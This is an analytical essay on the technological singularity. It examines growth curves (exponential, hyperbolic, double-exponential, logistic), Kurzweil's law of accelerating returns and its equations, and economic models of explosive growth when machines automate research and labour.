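# Does exponential growth in information technology lead to a sudden change in civilisation? The evidence and the competing models

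## The claim, and the growth curves it depends on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human life afterwards no longer resembles human life before. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expects it around the middle of this century. His argument starts from information technology, where measures of computing, storage and communication have improved for decades at a roughly constant percentage rate, or faster.

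The argument from that record to a break in history depends on three claims. The first is that information technology improves exponentially and will continue to do so for some decades. The second is that this improvement speeds up everything else, so that medicine, manufacturing and the economy as a whole start to move at something like the pace of computing. The third is that the speed-up is a break in history, different in scale from the changes people absorbed with railways or electricity. Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. Chips may get cheaper every year while the supply of houses, meals and nursing care grows hardly any faster. Or the whole economy may accelerate along a path it has followed for centuries, without a break. A chart of falling computer prices is evidence only about the first claim.

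### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity", a point after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. His account gives neither a date nor a formula.

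A few years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could reach ultraintelligence for about double the cost. Good cited no measured trend in this argument, and he said at the outset that he would not discuss transistors.

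The trend came from the chip industry. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled each year, reaching about 50. He saw no reason why the pace should not hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the origin of Moore's law, he extrapolated from five data points, and in 1975 he lowered the future pace to a doubling every two years. The museum also describes the prediction as self-fulfilling, since chip makers treated it as a schedule they had to meet. Whether the trend continues therefore depends on whether companies can afford to keep to that schedule.

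Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the steady improvement in computer hardware to predict when intelligence greater than human would arise. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways this might happen: computers become aware, networks become aware together with their users, people and computers become very closely linked, or biological methods improve the brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, and Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030 because hardware had improved so steadily. He said he would be wrong if engineers could not automate chip design, because performance would then level off early in the twenty-first century and no runaway would follow. Kurzweil later extended the chip trend into a law of accelerating returns, which covers evolution as well as technology.

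### What "singularity" means

These writers did not all mean the same event. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature and three main groups among them.

*Accelerating change*, Kurzweil's sense, is exponential or faster growth of technology that carries the economy and society along with it. It depends on all three steps in the chain. *Intelligence explosion*, Good's sense, is a process in which smarter systems build still smarter ones. It does not depend on the chip trend, and Muehlhauser (2012) defends it while explicitly not assuming that Moore's law will continue or that technological trends are exponential. *Prediction horizon*, one of the senses in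 which Vinge used "singularity", is the point past which nobody can foresee events. A society could reach it without any particular rate of growth.

The singularity also has two rarer meanings. Some writers, including Theodore Modis, place it at the middle of an S-curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Others use the word for literally infinite progress in finite time. Kurzweil's version does not involve this, since every quantity in it stays finite, and Sandberg found that few people, if any, think it plausible. He complained that critics nevertheless took the word in its mathematical sense and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

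### Four growth curves

Arguments about accelerating change are mostly about which growth curve the world is on. Four curves recur, and all of them can be illustrated with a quantity y that starts at 1 in year 0 and initially grows at about 1% a year, so the starting rate s is 0.01.

**Exponential growth** keeps the same percentage rate for ever. Its equation is dy/dt = s·y, with the solution y = e^(st), and every doubling takes ln 2 / s. If s is 1% a year, that is about 69 years.

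In **hyperbolic growth**, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The equation is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where B is above zero and measures the strength of the feedback. If B = 1, s = 0.01 per year and y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − st). The quantity doubles after 50 years, again after another 25 and again after another 12.5, and the formula goes to infinity at year 100. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960.

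The quantity becomes infinite at time 1/(B·s), so weaker feedback delays that date but does not remove it. With B = 0.1 it falls in year 1,000, and the first doubling takes 67 years. Few historical data sets are precise enough to distinguish that from the 69 years of exponential growth. Exponential growth, where B = 0, separates these curves from those with B below zero, where the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity gets larger. At B = −0.5, the first doubling takes 83 years and the next one 117.

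Some economists have ruled out the hyperbola because nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg discusses one such paper, by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, which argues that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He replies that a model can describe the present well without holding for all time. Physicists keep Newton's law of gravity although it yields infinities, which they read as the places where the law stops applying. The reply seems right, but if the formula must fail somewhere before year 100, we cannot tell from its success up to year 80 whether a great transformation or a levelling-off will follow.

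**Double-exponential growth** lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate rises exponentially with time, so dy/dt = s·e^(kt)·y, where k is the rate at which the growth rate itself grows. If k is also 1% a year, the solution is y = exp(e^(0.01t) − 1). The first doubling takes about 53 years, the second 34 and the third 25.5. Doubling times keep shortening, but y is finite at every date.

Sandberg reviews variations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a small change to the formula turns a finite curve into an infinite one. Multiplying the exponential's growth rate by (1 + ln y) gives exactly the double exponential just described. If the logarithm is squared, the formula goes to infinity, in this example around year 157. Noisy historical data will rarely settle which of these two curves is the better description.

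**An S-curve**, or logistic growth, follows dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while y is much smaller than K. The yearly increase is largest when y is half of K, and then it shrinks. The table uses K = 100.

| Curve | Growth rate at size y | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 90 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
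| Hyperbolic (B = 1) | 1% × y | 2 | 4 | 10 | infinite | none |
| Double-exponential (k = 1%) | 1% × (1 + ln y) | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 595 |
| S-curve (K = 100) | 1% × (1 − y/100) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

The shapes are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. The exponential is a straight line. The S-curve starts nearly straight, then gradually flattens. The double exponential bends upwards throughout, and the hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical at year 100. Another way to compare the curves is to plot the growth rate against the size reached, as in the second column of the table. The resulting line is level for the exponential, rises for the hyperbola and falls for the S-curve.

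Neither plot does much to distinguish an early S-curve from an exponential. After a century, the S-curve in the table is less than 2% below the exponential, and with a ceiling of 1,000 the gap would be under 0.2%. A hundred years of records accurate to within a few per cent would not be enough to tell whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or absent. The S-curve in the table reaches its midpoint at about year 460, when the exponential is twice as high. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a coming slowdown, though the fact that S-curves are common in nature is also weak evidence that one is near.

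Anything that uses up matter or energy must have some limit to its growth. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. The limits on knowledge are much looser, since physics allows something like 10^43 bits in a one-kilogram object a metre in size. Limits this distant are no help in predicting growth this century. Identifying limits that could matter sooner, such as the cost of a chip factory, requires evidence about particular technologies.

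### An exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee" where slow growth suddenly becomes fast, although popular accounts often place the present at one. In the running example, the curve starting 69 years later is the same curve at twice the height, so every stretch is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. The curve only seems to bend, about two centuries before wherever the chart ends. On ordinary axes, it passes a seventh of the chart's height at about year 305 if the chart ends at year 500, and at about year 805 if the chart ends at year 1,000. An observer at any date would also find that half of the level reached so far had been added in the latest 69 years, and could easily conclude that the decisive moment was now.

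Predicting a break at a given time therefore requires something besides an exponential. The prediction may rest on a faster curve, such as a hyperbola or a double exponential. A hyperbola's formula includes a date at which the curve becomes infinite. A double exponential's growth rate itself rises by a steady percentage, so change keeps getting faster, but the formula sets no date. A forecaster who uses it still has to say what rate of change would count as a break.

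The other possibility is that something new happens once a trend crosses a fixed threshold. Sandberg calls the simplest case a "linear takeover". Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start, and onlookers notice little until it passes through and beyond the narrow human range. Growth in this model never accelerates, so the sudden change comes entirely from crossing the threshold, and it is only as credible as the claim that crossing it changes how the world works.

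Vinge's forecast has this form, with the computing power of the brain as the threshold. He reported that at a workshop in 1992, one minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years and the larger in about 66. A ten-million-fold disagreement therefore changes the date by only 46 years, which is why forecasters can offer a date while knowing so little about the threshold. The arithmetic fails badly if the trend ends early. It also covers only hardware, and Vinge expected the software to be the trickier part.

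### What would count as a break

Scholarly definitions of the singularity tend to be broad. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. Nobody could check that against data without first agreeing on what "radically" means. Two narrower terms can be used instead.

*Explosive growth* means growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year). That is about ten times the present rate, and the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years instead of about 23. This test is easy to apply, but it would miss an upheaval that national accounts measure poorly.

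A *discontinuous transition* is a lasting rise in the growth rate far larger than the preceding trend would predict. To test for one, an analyst has to name the quantity, fit a curve to the data from before the suspected break, and check whether later growth stays well above the projection for longer than it would in a boom or a post-war recovery. The economist Robin Hanson's account of world output, as Sandberg summarises it, sets a demanding standard for such a transition, though it rests on only two examples. Hanson divided the past into growth modes (long periods with a roughly constant growth rate) for hunting, farming and industry, with fitted doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. At each change of mode, the growth rate rose roughly a hundredfold or more, and the change took less time than one doubling of the old economy.

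Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on the curve chosen as the preceding trend. By year 90, the hyperbola in the running example is growing at 10% a year, ten times its starting rate. Someone who had assumed exponential growth would see a clear discontinuity, while someone who had fitted the hyperbola from the beginning would see the same trend continuing, even once growth reached 30%. An economy can therefore reach explosive growth without a discontinuous transition. A discontinuous transition can also happen without explosive growth, for instance if growth that has long been steady at 3% a year rises to 10% and stays there.

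## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil published the full argument in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He expanded it into a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a mathematical appendix called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), and restated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The core idea in all of them is that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress compounds. Over those years he corrected the equations, reported a different pattern of growth and described the Singularity in different terms, but he kept 2045, the date he set for it in 2005.

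### Two feedbacks

In the essay, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces more capable methods, which create the next stage. DNA stored the results of earlier evolution in digital form. Computer-aided design lets engineers produce the next generation of computers faster than they could on paper. He concludes that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process rises exponentially.

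Investment adds another feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into improving it. Kurzweil says this turns exponential growth into double-exponential growth.

Kurzweil gives two very different speeds for this acceleration. In his formula for computing, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years. He estimates from lists of historical milestones that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. From that faster figure he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. A rate that doubles smoothly every ten years gives about 15,000, and getting 20,000 requires crediting each decade with the rate at its end. This discrepancy hardly matters, but the unit is a bigger problem because nobody can measure a "year of progress" the way engineers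 measure calculations per second.

### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each "paradigm", his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve and flattens as it nears its limits. A new paradigm then takes over, and overall growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found five paradigms in it: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide. He named three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, as the sixth paradigm.

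Critics objected that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil answered that technology draws on different resources, which are the tools it has already produced and the ingenuity of people working in changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit computation, but expected those limits to take effect only in a couple of centuries.

A chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential, depending on how high each one reaches and when the next begins. If a new paradigm arrives every 20 years and each raises the ceiling a thousandfold, growth averages one doubling every two years. If the gaps between paradigms keep lengthening, growth is slower than exponential, and if they keep shortening, it is faster. Sandberg describes work by Meyer and Vallée in which S-curves for individual technologies combine into what is probably a hyperbola.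 So a succession of paradigms does not by itself favour one long-run curve over another.

The record up to 2001 held only four handovers. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had relied on much the same sequence in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He wrote that several new technologies were in sight, but for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, complains that Kurzweil picked his examples and left out the many technologies that have broken his law. That objection hardly affects the computing chart, but it weakens the claim that the law covers all of technology.

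### The equations

The mathematical model has two quantities besides time. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = c₁·W and dW/dt = c₂·V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow at the constant relative rate c₁c₂, which is ordinary exponential growth, or Moore's law.

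His data did not fit it. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He therefore added the money spent on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate c₄, so that N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing in use, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

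The percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), and that rate itself rises exponentially. The solution is W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)], a true double exponential.

The 2001 essay has a different formula at this point, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises linearly with time. After 200 years the rate is twice what it was after 100, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential keeps doubling at regular intervals. Kurzweil nevertheless called the formula a double exponential, and Sandberg repeats both the t² and the label. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

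The appendix also derives a double exponential without assuming that spending grows. Kurzweil reasons that a network with n users is worth n·log(n), because each user gains from the others but with diminishing returns. He applies this to knowledge, which gives dW/dt = W·(1 + ln W). This is the double-exponential equation of the previous section, which Moravec had already solved in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). But Kurzweil offers no evidence that knowledge of chip design grows in line with the value of a network to its users.

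### The fitted curve

Neither derivation fixes the numbers. Those come from a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines and reused unchanged in 2005:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent is 6 − 11 = −5 in 1900, which gives roughly one calculation a day, and 20.4 − 11 = 9.4 in 2000. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the curve.

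| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

This curve is a double exponential, so the t² slip of 2001 did not affect Kurzweil's forecasts. But it fits badly with the mechanism meant to explain it. In the spending model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending. In the fitted curve, that growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year, so spending on computing should have grown by 1.2% a year too. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasting, reports that he expected annual spending to rise from $10¹¹ in 2005 to $10¹² by 2030, which is nearly 10% a year. At that pace, the growth rate of computing power should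 double every seven or eight years, not every 57 as in the fitted curve. Comparing a forecast with a historical fit is rough, but the gap is wide. The equations give a reason why the curve might bend upwards, but they greatly overstate how much.

In his main statement of the law in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes computing power per dollar as following a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every sixteen months. This is ordinary exponential growth, without the upward bend of his earlier version, and it is slower than the rate his earlier formula gives for 2000. He also states the law more narrowly than before, claiming that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He still writes that the early 2020s brought "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", although an exponential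 curve has no such part because its percentage growth rate is constant.

### What knowledge does to computing power

Kurzweil calls the assumption V = c₁·W conservative because the gains from separate innovations usually multiply. If a better circuit, a better processor layout and a better algorithm each double the speed, the three together make a computer eight times as fast. Taken literally, this means computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, or V = e^W.

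*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models how computer speed, V, grows with knowledge, W. If V = e^W and a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law. If computers instead produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, V follows the hyperbola of the previous section and goes to infinity at a finite date. If computers produce the knowledge but V = W, growth is only exponential. These last two cases have the same feedback and starting rate, and differ only in how much speed each extra piece of knowledge adds.

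Moravec thought e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a growing stock of it takes more computing to search. But when he weakened the link to e raised to the square root of W, and then to e raised to the fourth root of W, the model still produced an infinity. The infinity disappeared only when he reduced the link to V = W. It returned when he assumed that knowledge increases the number of computers as well as the power of each, so that total computing grows as W².

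That last variant is awkward for Kurzweil, whose equations have spending grow independently of knowledge. Sandberg saw no reason for this, and pointed out that if knowledge raised spending at all, the model would go to infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil himself describes such an influence when he says that people invest more because the technology has become more cost-effective, and when he attributes economic growth to the growing power of technology in the appendix. If he had included this influence in his equations, he would have derived a hyperbola.

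Kurzweil discusses equations of this kind in the appendix but rejects them because the trends to date match a double exponential, and because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. But finite resources also rule out an endless double exponential. And people did nearly all of this research in the twentieth century, so a good match to past data is weak evidence of which link will hold once computers contribute more of the knowledge.

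### From brain capacity to 2045

Kurzweil connects cheap computing to a change in human life by comparing computers with brains. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For the whole human race, he assumed ten billion brains, which gave 2 × 10²⁶. In 2005 he lowered the figure for one brain to 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce the function of every brain region. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

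On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. One cent buys one brain's capacity around 2037. He gave the same three dates in 2001 and 2005 because halving the threshold makes each date less than a year earlier.

Larger errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power also change the date little, as in Vinge's forecast. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The curve passes that level in 2017 and the 10¹⁹ needed for a detailed simulation in 2031. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) cites published estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. Even across that range,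 the crossing date varies only from 2015 to 2046.

Kurzweil uses a further threshold to date the Singularity. In the questions and answers he wrote to accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. According to AI Impacts, the book reaches this figure by predicting that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which is as much as all human brains together. Spending $10¹² on computers in a year would then buy a billion times that capacity.

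These figures do not quite agree with the appendix to the same book, where $1,000 buys that much only around 2049. At $10¹² of spending, the fitted curve gives about 24 million times humanity's capacity in 2045. The curve is so steep that this discrepancy shifts the date by only four years. The choice of a billion as the threshold affects the date more. Kurzweil estimates that the computers built in a single year will already match all living human intelligence in the early 2030s, and he says only that this would not yet be a profound enough expansion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why it would not be, and I agree, since nothing about the growth of computing makes a billion special. If he had set the threshold at equality with humanity, the same method would have put the Singularity more than a decade earlier.

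In 2024 Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but redefined the Singularity as the merging of people with AI, through brains connected to computers in the cloud. He predicts that this will extend human minds many millions of times by then, and writes that progress is on schedule. But if computing power doubles every sixteen months, it will grow by a factor of about 93,000 between 2023 and 2045, compared with about 220 million under the old formula, so the 2005 calculation no longer leads to 2045.

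### The software of intelligence

Kurzweil's 2001 essay calls fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence, which also requires what he terms the software of intelligence. He expected this software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanning resolution was doubling every year, and researchers already had working models of about two dozen brain regions. He thought they would have models of every region by the mid-2020s.

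AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil shows this work to be fast in some sense but never compares it in years with the progress of hardware, so readers cannot tell whether the software will be ready in time. Doubling the scanning data also does not guarantee that understanding will double. Solomonoff instead saw a general theory of problem-solving as the critical bottleneck, and estimated that it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

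By 2024 Kurzweil was crediting AI's breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. His timing has some support, since capable software did arrive while hardware was getting cheaper. But the software did not come from brain scans, whose exponential growth he had extrapolated to forecast it, so its arrival does not support his forecasting method.

### The source of the rupture

In 2001 Kurzweil described the Singularity as a rupture in the fabric of human history, but in the same essay he conceded that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The rupture exists only from the limited perspective of present-day people, who will see technology change faster than they can follow. It therefore depends on how fast people can adapt as well as on how fast technology grows, and the fitted curve covers only the technology. Kurzweil also expects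 people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up, and those who do might not experience a rupture at all.

In Kurzweil's account, change outruns unenhanced people because machines take over research. He asks readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. For them, a year would be like a millennium. In the later questions and answers, the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves too rapidly for ordinary human intelligence to follow.

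Solomonoff's equations isolate the effect of this assumption. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, counting people and equally capable machines, and set it to 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the annual spending on machine researchers. Then:

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money pays for researchers, who improve computers. If the community stays at its human size, x keeps doubling every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17. This is ordinary exponential growth, more than three times slower than Kurzweil's curve in 2000. Once machines join the community, c rises, the doubling time shortens, and further machines get cheaper. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date.

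With R = 0.1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, and the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to about 4½ years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to about 21½. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

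Kendiukhov reaches a similar result with a single equation. AI grows exponentially while human engineers of fixed ability improve it. When AI matches them and takes over the work, its growth rate depends on its own level, and the curve becomes a hyperbola. In his illustration, AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles every 18 months. It catches up after ten years and goes to infinity about two years later. If the growth rate depends instead on the logarithm of AI's level, the curve is again a double exponential. Kendiukhov adds that the trend so far is not enough to tell which relationship is right, because any of them can fit it with a suitable constant.

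These models show that Kurzweil's conclusion rests on the assumption that machines will take over research. His fitted curve serves mainly to estimate when the hardware for this will be affordable. If the curve holds until 2045 but machines never do research on their own, computing becomes extremely cheap, but nothing in the formula links this to faster progress in medicine, construction or the rest of the economy. If machines do take over research, growth explodes even if computing improves at only Solomonoff's four-year doubling rate.

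Solomonoff also assumes that a community twice the size improves computers twice as fast, however good the computers already are. If each further improvement takes enough extra work, progress would not explode even if machines did all the research.

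## What economic growth models require for an explosion

The extra work each improvement takes is a standard quantity in growth economics, and it helps to explain why growth has not exploded in any rich economy so far. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) puts US growth at about 2% a year for the past 150 years. He adds that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet are not 100 million times as productive. Cheaper computing has therefore not been enough by itself to speed up economic growth.

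### Why growth stays steady

In the standard model, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings and computers), labour L and the level of technology A:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here α is about a third, roughly capital's share of income. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output rises by only 26%, because each worker has twice as many machines to run. But wear and tear doubles, so a country that saves a fixed share of its income eventually spends all its savings on replacing worn-out machines, and growth from capital alone stops.

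Long-run growth has to come from technology, and so far technology has come from people. The usual equation is

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many make twice the progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is above zero if old ideas help people to find new ones, and below zero if the easy ideas have gone.

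For A to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, research effort, R, has to keep growing too, and A then grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as R. This ratio is the *returns to research*, the number of times a technology doubles when the effort put into it doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of 0.32 for the US economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, increasing research effort by 3% a year raises productivity by only about 1% a year. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. No country can raise that share forever, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population.

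### Machines that do research

Suppose machines take over research, and research effort grows in proportion to the technology they run on. R is then a multiple of A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = s·A^(λ+φ)

This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with B = λ + φ − 1. Growth is hyperbolic if λ + φ exceeds 1, which is equivalent to returns to research above 1. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the growth rate declines even though machines do all the work.

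If λ = 1 and growth starts at 1% a year, φ = 0.5 gives returns to research of 2. The first doubling takes 59 years, the next takes 41, and the formula goes to infinity in year 200. With φ = −2, the returns are 1/3, and the first doubling takes 150 years and the next 600. Solomonoff's equations correspond to λ = 1 and φ = 1, far above the threshold.

Economy-wide estimates of the returns to research are well below the level needed for an explosion if research effort grows only as fast as technology. An explosion that starts in research therefore needs either a field with much better returns or research effort that grows faster than technology. The first possibility is why economists want to measure the returns in AI software. Research effort would grow that fast if a richer economy could buy more researchers.

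### Workers that factories can build

Machines that can do every job are a kind of capital, so a firm can reinvest its output in more machine workers. In a review written at the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu represent such an economy as Y = A·K^β, where Y is output, A is productivity and K is capital, including the machine workers. If adding a second identical factory and staff doubles output, β is 1.

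The feedback is easiest to follow through one doubling of output. Investment doubles, so in time K doubles as well, and with β = 1 this alone doubles output again. Spending on research also doubles, which at returns of 0.32 eventually raises A by 25%. Together they multiply output by 2.5, more than the doubling that set them off, and growth speeds up. The general condition for hyperbolic growth is

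λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

so β has to exceed 0.68. Research with returns of a third, which could not sustain an explosion alone, is then enough.

The same condition explains why today's economy does not explode. Only ordinary capital accumulates, and its share of US income has averaged about 0.35 since 1950. Adding 0.32 gives 0.67, so a doubling of output leads to a further rise of only 59%, and each round of feedback is smaller than the last.

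Labour did accumulate in the distant past. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the last 10,000 years higher output led to larger populations, so labour, capital and technology reinforced each other and growth accelerated. Falling birth rates broke this feedback as countries got richer, and AI that replaces labour would restore it. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

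Growth could become explosive even if technology stood still. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and let the economy invest a share s of its output in capital and in AI workers that cost c dollars each. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000 per worker. They estimate that the actual cost is also about $15,000, assuming a brain performs 10^15 operations a second and computing costs what it did when they wrote.

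That estimate looks too low because it is the price of the computing for one year of work, whereas the equation uses the price of a machine that keeps working. The chip they use as an example costs $60,000, including three years of electricity, and does the work of 1.6 brains, so the price per worker is about $37,000. Growth would then be nearer 16% a year, before allowing for chips that wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if 30% of the stock wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to reach explosive growth.

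Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed matters more than either correction. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs ten times as much, and growth on the paper's original figures drops from 30% to 6%. But on the paper's estimate, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in about eight years. In this model the economy's growth rate doubles each time the price of an AI worker falls by about 63%, which takes three and a half years at that pace. A steady exponential fall in the price of computing therefore produces double-exponential growth in output, as long as machines can do all the work.

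Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar argument but reach a more moderate figure of 20–30% growth a year. In their model, once people are no longer essential, output grows as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They base the figure on the historical rate of Moore's law and assume that energy does not limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an older model by Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2020 review covers a wider range of models. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, its scenarios range from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time, depending on how well capital replaces labour and whether machines automate research.

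### Weak links

In these models, growth explodes only if machines can replace people throughout the economy. If machines can do only some jobs, the jobs that still need people limit growth.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the standard model of this problem. They treat AI as one more stage of automation, in which machines take over tasks from people while every task remains necessary. They start from William Baumol's "cost disease", in which activities that hardly improve, such as nursing, take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Activities that are essential but hard to improve eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows.

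The strength of the brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another when it gets cheaper. Above 1, plenty of one thing can make up for a lack of another. Below 1, the scarce tasks limit output. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i and all tasks have equal weight, total output is

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ. Suppose every Yᵢ starts at 1, so output is also 1. If Yᵢ becomes unlimited for half of the tasks, their terms shrink to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and output doubles. It can't rise further until the other half improves. If Yᵢ becomes unlimited for 90% of tasks, output rises at most tenfold, and for 99%, at most a hundredfold.

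Most of this gain comes early. Making half the tasks ten times as productive raises output to 1.8, and a further millionfold improvement adds less than 0.2. Decades more of Moore's law would add little to growth if computers kept doing the same jobs.

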